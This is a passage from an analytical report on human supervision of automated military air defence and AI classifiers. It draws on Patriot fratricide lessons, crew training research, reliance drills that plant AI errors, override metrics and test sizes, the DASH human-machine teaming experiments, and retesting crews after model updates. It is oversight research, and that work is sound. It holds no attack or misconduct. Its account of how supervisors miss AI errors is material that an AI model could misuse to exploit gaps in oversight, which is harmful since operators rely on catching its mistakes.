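A separate memo may affect operators sooner. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 5 November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns requests for permission, not vetoes at a console. Still, an organisation that records the risk of holding back should record wrongful engagements just as carefully, or its staff will learn that only holding back counts as a mistake.

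### Whether the control means anything

US air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has made human control meaningless in two ways. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and as armed forces have handed one task after another to them, people have come to accept a smaller human role as normal. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, so Bode and Watts fear that this practice will set the standard for other autonomous weapons before governments agree on one. They consider better training necessary but not enough, and want international law to adopt their conditions for operators, including the ability to question the system's choices.

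An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that the important judgement comes when a person authorises force, before deploying the weapon. It also argues that talk of keeping humans "in the loop" implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell it has fired.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision made in advance counts as control. It does if the person who made it could foresee what the weapon would do within the limits they set. A shell's behavior is reasonably predictable. Patriot's is less so, and its users did not expect it to treat a descending Tornado jet as a missile. A learned classifier is even harder to predict, because even its engineers may not know how it will respond to an unfamiliar aircraft. Tight limits on place, time and speed matter more for such a system because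 they hold even when the classifier is wrong.

Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive. Their evidence includes a close study of four air defence systems involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. Those cases show how human control fails but not how often it works. Taken strictly, their conditions also seem to rule out automatic fire against a missile salvo, since no operator could question each choice in time. Hawley, who is wary of automation, thinks such attacks require it. A government that agrees with him should not claim that the person at the console controls each launch. The people who set the limits have more control over the outcome and should be accountable for it.

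## Training crews and testing whether they can override

Limits set in advance leave a crew with fewer decisions to supervise, but the crew still has to recognise the wrong ones and stop them in time. Training teaches crews to do this, and only a test can show whether they have learned it. Most of the evidence on training comes from Patriot, which follows written rules, but much of it should apply to learned systems because it concerns how people learn when to doubt a machine. A learned system's errors are harder to predict, so its crews probably need more training than Patriot's.

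### What researchers recommended after 2003

After Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant. The laboratory's staff spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They recommended giving operators meaningful oversight of engagements and reconsidering how much expertise the job requires. The Defense Science Board added that crews should practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

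Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) reported in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army had been teaching air battles much as it taught crews to set up the equipment, as a series of steps to perform correctly. A trainee could pass every step and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle. The researchers wanted crews to work through realistic scenarios under an expert, who would explain afterwards why each decision had been right or wrong.

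They warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they recognise it and start to game it. Adding the errors of 2003 to the course would not be enough, because crews would learn to spot those particular errors and might miss others. Operators also need to know how often, when and why the automation fails, so the Army has to test the software beyond its limits and be "brutally honest" about the results. For a learned classifier, engineers can at least tell crews what the training data covered and which test cases it got wrong.

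The largest gap was in training time. A US officer with no Patriot training could qualify to run a battery's engagements in about eight months, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller handling flights between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either of the longer programmes is the right length, and a long course can still be bad. But they cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Israel also tested its operators periodically after they qualified and automatically removed anyone who failed from alert duty.

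### What changed and what did not

The Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems of 2003. A unit trained to test it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reported in 2007 that the unit had completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives. During the test, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent".

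The testers also rewrote test events to suit what the crews could manage. This can make a test useless, because a good result no longer shows that the crew could handle a hard case, and a bad one could be the fault of either the software or the training. The Army's evaluators concluded that the training standard fell short of what operators needed for the new software. They could require a plan to fix a hardware fault, but they had no authority to require one from the commands responsible for training. The request to release the software contained little about the problem.

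By 2017 Hawley saw some improvements. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, taught trainees to query the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in the training. But it had not made the training much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still left hands-on roles before they became proficient. Tests of software upgrades continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, especially when operators faced unscripted, unfamiliar events. Hawley gives no counts, so it's unclear whether these incidents had become rarer.

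Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9. Losing track of the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias averaged 3.0.

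Most soldiers thought the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not automatically defer to the system. They may be right, but someone who relied on the system too much without realising it would give the same answer. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the others, though the groups were too small to compare statistically.

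The interviews also suggest that parts of the old approach had survived. Soldiers had learned much of how Patriot works by studying on their own, often while deployed, while training and evaluation concentrated on how to change its settings. Crews abroad typically worked for 12 to 24 hours at a time, but such long watches were hard to practise at home. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes, such as explaining why the system acts as it does and training crew members in each other's jobs. They also called for standard measures of supervisory skill, because evaluations often looked only at outcomes, such as whether the crew had destroyed the missile or avoided friendly fire. A crew can achieve these by luck or because the system made no mistake.

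### Drills with planted errors

One way to test whether people notice a system's mistakes is to plant some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An investigator secretly makes the advice worse, and the user passes by rejecting it. Companies run similar tests by sending their staff fake scam emails, and airports do so by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

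A drill can do harm if someone acts on the false advice or if a real emergency begins during it. Hunter and colleagues would therefore run military drills only in a dedicated training environment, with sessions long enough to test sustained vigilance. Staff may also become anxious about being tricked, switch to AI tools that nobody monitors, or start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the drill's purpose afterwards and watching for these effects. They outline an experiment with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they didn't run it, so the benefit is unproven.

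Rejecting good advice could be as dangerous for a defence crew as accepting bad advice. The basic drill would not detect this error, because an operator who overrode every decision would pass. The drill should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, such as engaging a real missile flying along a friendly return route, and record how often the crew overrides them.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Engineers can collect recorded or simulated inputs that the model gets wrong and play them to the crew. Changing a label by hand, so that an airliner appears as a missile, is easier, but everything else on the screen still fits an airliner. That makes the error easier to catch than one in which bad data affect both the label and the rest of the display. Engineers need handmade errors only for failures that they fear but have not yet seen.

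Network defenders can run some drills on the live system. For example, a tester could have the software wrongly isolate a spare laptop and time how long an analyst takes to release it. Planting false tracks in a live missile battery would be reckless because the crew might fire, and because operators who had seen several drills might mistake the next real missile for another drill.

### What to measure

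A useful test needs at least four measures, which people should choose before it begins.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Correct overrides that took effect in time, as a share of all the system's errors |
| Correct actions stopped | False overrides, as a share of all the system's correct actions |
| Slow override time | The time within which the crew had overridden 95% of the errors |
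| Value of the team | Harm per 1,000 decisions with the crew and system together, compared with each alone |

The first two belong together because signal detection theory predicts a trade-off between them.

An average override time can hide failures because it leaves out the errors a crew never overrides. Suppose a crew has 8 seconds to override each of 100 errors. It overrides 90 of them in an average of 4 seconds and never reacts to the other 10. Judged by the average, the crew seems to have time to spare, but there is no time by which it has overridden 95% of all the errors. The audit rule in SecODD also avoids hiding such failures, because it requires 95% of responses to arrive in time.

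The fourth measure is whether the supervisor improves the results. Testers would replay the same engagements with the crew supervising the system, with the system unsupervised, and with the crew working by hand. A crew can't fight a large missile salvo by hand, so for those engagements testers would compare only the first two.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an operator who is asleep scores 99.9%. Accuracy also depends on how many errors the testers planted. Take the supervisor from the earlier example, who stops 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones:

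| Share of decisions that are wrong | System alone | System with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, in the test | 80% correct | 92% correct |
| 1%, in service | 99% correct | about 95% correct |

The supervisor behaves the same way in both settings, but makes the system more accurate in the test and less accurate in service. Testers should therefore measure the two shares separately, then combine them using the error rate they expect in service and the harm each kind of mistake causes.

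Questionnaires about trust can't replace the measures either, because people's answers can differ from their behaviour, as the West Point cadets' did. Hawley makes a similar point about asking operators to judge new equipment, since people unfamiliar with it "don't know what they don't know". Patriot's developers assumed operators could make up for the system's known classification errors, but no test before 2003 checked whether they could.

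### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the Army wants to show with 95% confidence that crews miss no more than 5% of the system's errors. If crews really missed 5%, the chance that they would catch n independent errors in a row would be

0.95ⁿ

If crews miss 5% of errors, the probability that they catch every error in a test is 5.1% with 58 errors and 4.8% with 59. Crews that catch all 59 therefore meet the standard, because crews with a miss rate of 5% or more would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time.

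Good crews will often fail this test. Those that miss only 1% of errors have a 55% chance of catching all 59. A longer test that allows a miss or two gives the same assurance and is fairer to them:

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Chance that crews with a 1% miss rate pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

Testers have to choose the row beforehand. If they add trials after a miss until the crews pass, the 95% no longer holds.

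The errors must also be independent. Eight jets in one formation, all mislabelled for the same reason, count as one trial. The result is an average over the crews and kinds of error tested, so it can hide a bad crew. If nine crews in ten never missed an error and the tenth missed half, the average miss rate would be 5%. To get the same assurance about each of four kinds of error, an army would need 59 trials per kind, or 236 in all.

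Showing that false overrides are rare takes even more trials. To show that crews stop no more than 0.1% of correct actions, testers need about 3,000 correct actions without a single false override. In the earlier example, a veto over a very reliable system was clearly worthwhile only if the supervisor's false override rate was about that low.

Testers must plant nearly all the errors in a test, because too few occur naturally. If a system errs once in 1,000 engagements, it would take about 59,000 engagements to produce 59 errors. By comparison, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq.

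### Keeping crews from expecting the errors

Planting many errors in a test makes people look for them, so a crew may do much better in the test than on an ordinary night. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Defence crews probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, although doubting a radar track is a different task from finding a tool in a picture.

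Spreading the errors out reduces the problem but takes time. The table assumes a simulator that presents one decision a minute.

| Planted errors | Decisions needed for 59 errors | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 295 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 5,900 | 98 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59,000 | 983 hours |

The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise. Twelve crews could split the 98 hours into sessions of about eight hours each, which would also test them when they were tired. Each crew would encounter about five errors.

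Testers can also keep errors unexpected by telling crews that errors may occur without saying when or how many. They can make some sessions free of errors, so that crews don't take a quiet shift as a sign that one is due. They can include correct decisions that look odd, so that crews can't treat everything strange as a planted error. New scenarios prevent the gaming that Hawley and colleagues described.

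Testers should separately score the first system error each crew meets, because it comes closest to the surprise of a real one and the crew is more alert afterward. If 12 crews catch about 70% of their first errors and 95% of later ones, the 70% is the better guide to how crews would perform on an ordinary night, although a figure from 12 trials is rough.

Some distortion will remain, but testers can estimate it by running part of the test at a higher error rate. If crews catch 95% of errors when one decision in five is wrong and 85% when one in 100 is, they will probably catch less than 85% when one in 1,000 is. Testers would then do best to treat the 85% result as an upper limit on what crews will achieve in service.

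### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest collection of evidence on the fourth measure. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

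| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. In one set of experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

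This is discouraging for anyone supervising a very accurate classifier, who is probably the less accurate of the two. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. But in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision in every case, whereas a supervisor who intervenes only occasionally has fewer chances to override a correct action. Three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance.

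Part of the measured loss may also be due to chance, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck. The results varied widely between experiments. The analysis combined overall scores such as accuracy, without separating the errors people caught from the correct actions they stopped, so it can't show whether they prevented the few mistakes that would have done the most harm. It is a strong reason to test a crew against the unsupervised system, but it doesn't show how well an air defence crew would perform.

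### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been running experiments on people working with AI, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers and military operators spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building and trying battle management tools. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* describes the first sprint, and two more followed in 2025.

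In the summer of 2025, seven teams in DASH 2 built tools that recommend which weapon to use against an identified target. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on the speed, quantity and quality of their solutions. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

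DASH 3, held in September 2025, dealt with whole plans of action. Seven teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators in a simulated war. One problem was how to protect a drifting Navy ship (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

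These accounts don't describe a test of override. They contain no mention of planted errors, or of how often operators rejected bad recommendations or good ones. The 97% and 48% figures compare the best software with people. They don't measure what the two achieved together, or show whether anyone noticed the 3% of plans that weren't viable. The organisers watched for hallucinations, in which an AI makes things up, and observed none, so operators had no chance to show that they could catch one.

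The more recommendations a tool produces, the harder it is for a person to check them all. One tool in DASH 2 gave valid recommendations only 70% of the time before a proposed fix. If such a tool offered 300 solutions, about 90 would be invalid, and a person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check them all. An Air Force commander told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker", but that role does not ensure that the person has time to check the options.

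Henley also reports that operators came to trust the AI more as they used it. One operator who was sceptical at first called some of its plans "80% solutions" and a good foundation. That sounds like sensible use of a planning aid. However, growing trust is a sign of good supervision only if the operators also got better at rejecting bad plans.

The Air Force continued the work in July 2026, when developers were building tools at another DASH, according to its *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork in a separate battle management experiment. Future events could test override at little extra cost, since the operators, simulator and software are already in one place. The organisers would need to plant bad recommendations and record how the operators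 responded.

### Retesting after an update

A crew learns where its system tends to fail, but an update can move the failures elsewhere. In the earlier example, most of the system's errors fell among 100 tracks that had not answered a friend-or-foe challenge, and a crew that knew this stopped all 100. Engineers might then retrain the model so that it handles those tracks perfectly but makes 30 errors among the others.

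| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the crew stops | 40 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 30 |
| Correct actions the crew stops | 60 | 100 |

The new model is more accurate, but until someone discovers that the crew's old habit no longer works, the crew misses three times as many errors and stops more correct actions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019 with people and a simulated AI. An update that improved the AI could make the pair perform worse if it introduced errors in cases where the person had learned to trust the AI.

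The problems with Post-Deployment Build 6 show that a rule-based system also needs retesting with its crew, because testing the software alone can't reveal how the crew will respond to new errors.

Engineers can find scenarios for testing crews on a retrained system by running a large library of recorded tracks through the old and new versions, which doesn't require operators. They can't design the scenarios from a list of changed rules, because retraining doesn't produce one. If the versions disagree on 400 of 100,000 tracks, engineers can work out which version was right about each of the 400 and plant the new version's mistakes in the next crew test. They should also include some older errors, because crews may have forgotten how to catch them, and some situations that aren't in the library.

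Nobody seems to know how quickly crews adjust to an update. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that few examined how these teams develop over the long term.

If engineers update a model every week, testing crews with 59 planted errors each time is probably impractical. Engineers could group the updates into a few larger releases a year and test each with crews before it enters service. An urgent fix might have to go in sooner, with the system in consent mode wherever the crew has time to approve each action. Under the release rules, a failed crew test should keep the software out of service, just as a failed interceptor would, even if the developer promises to fix the training later.
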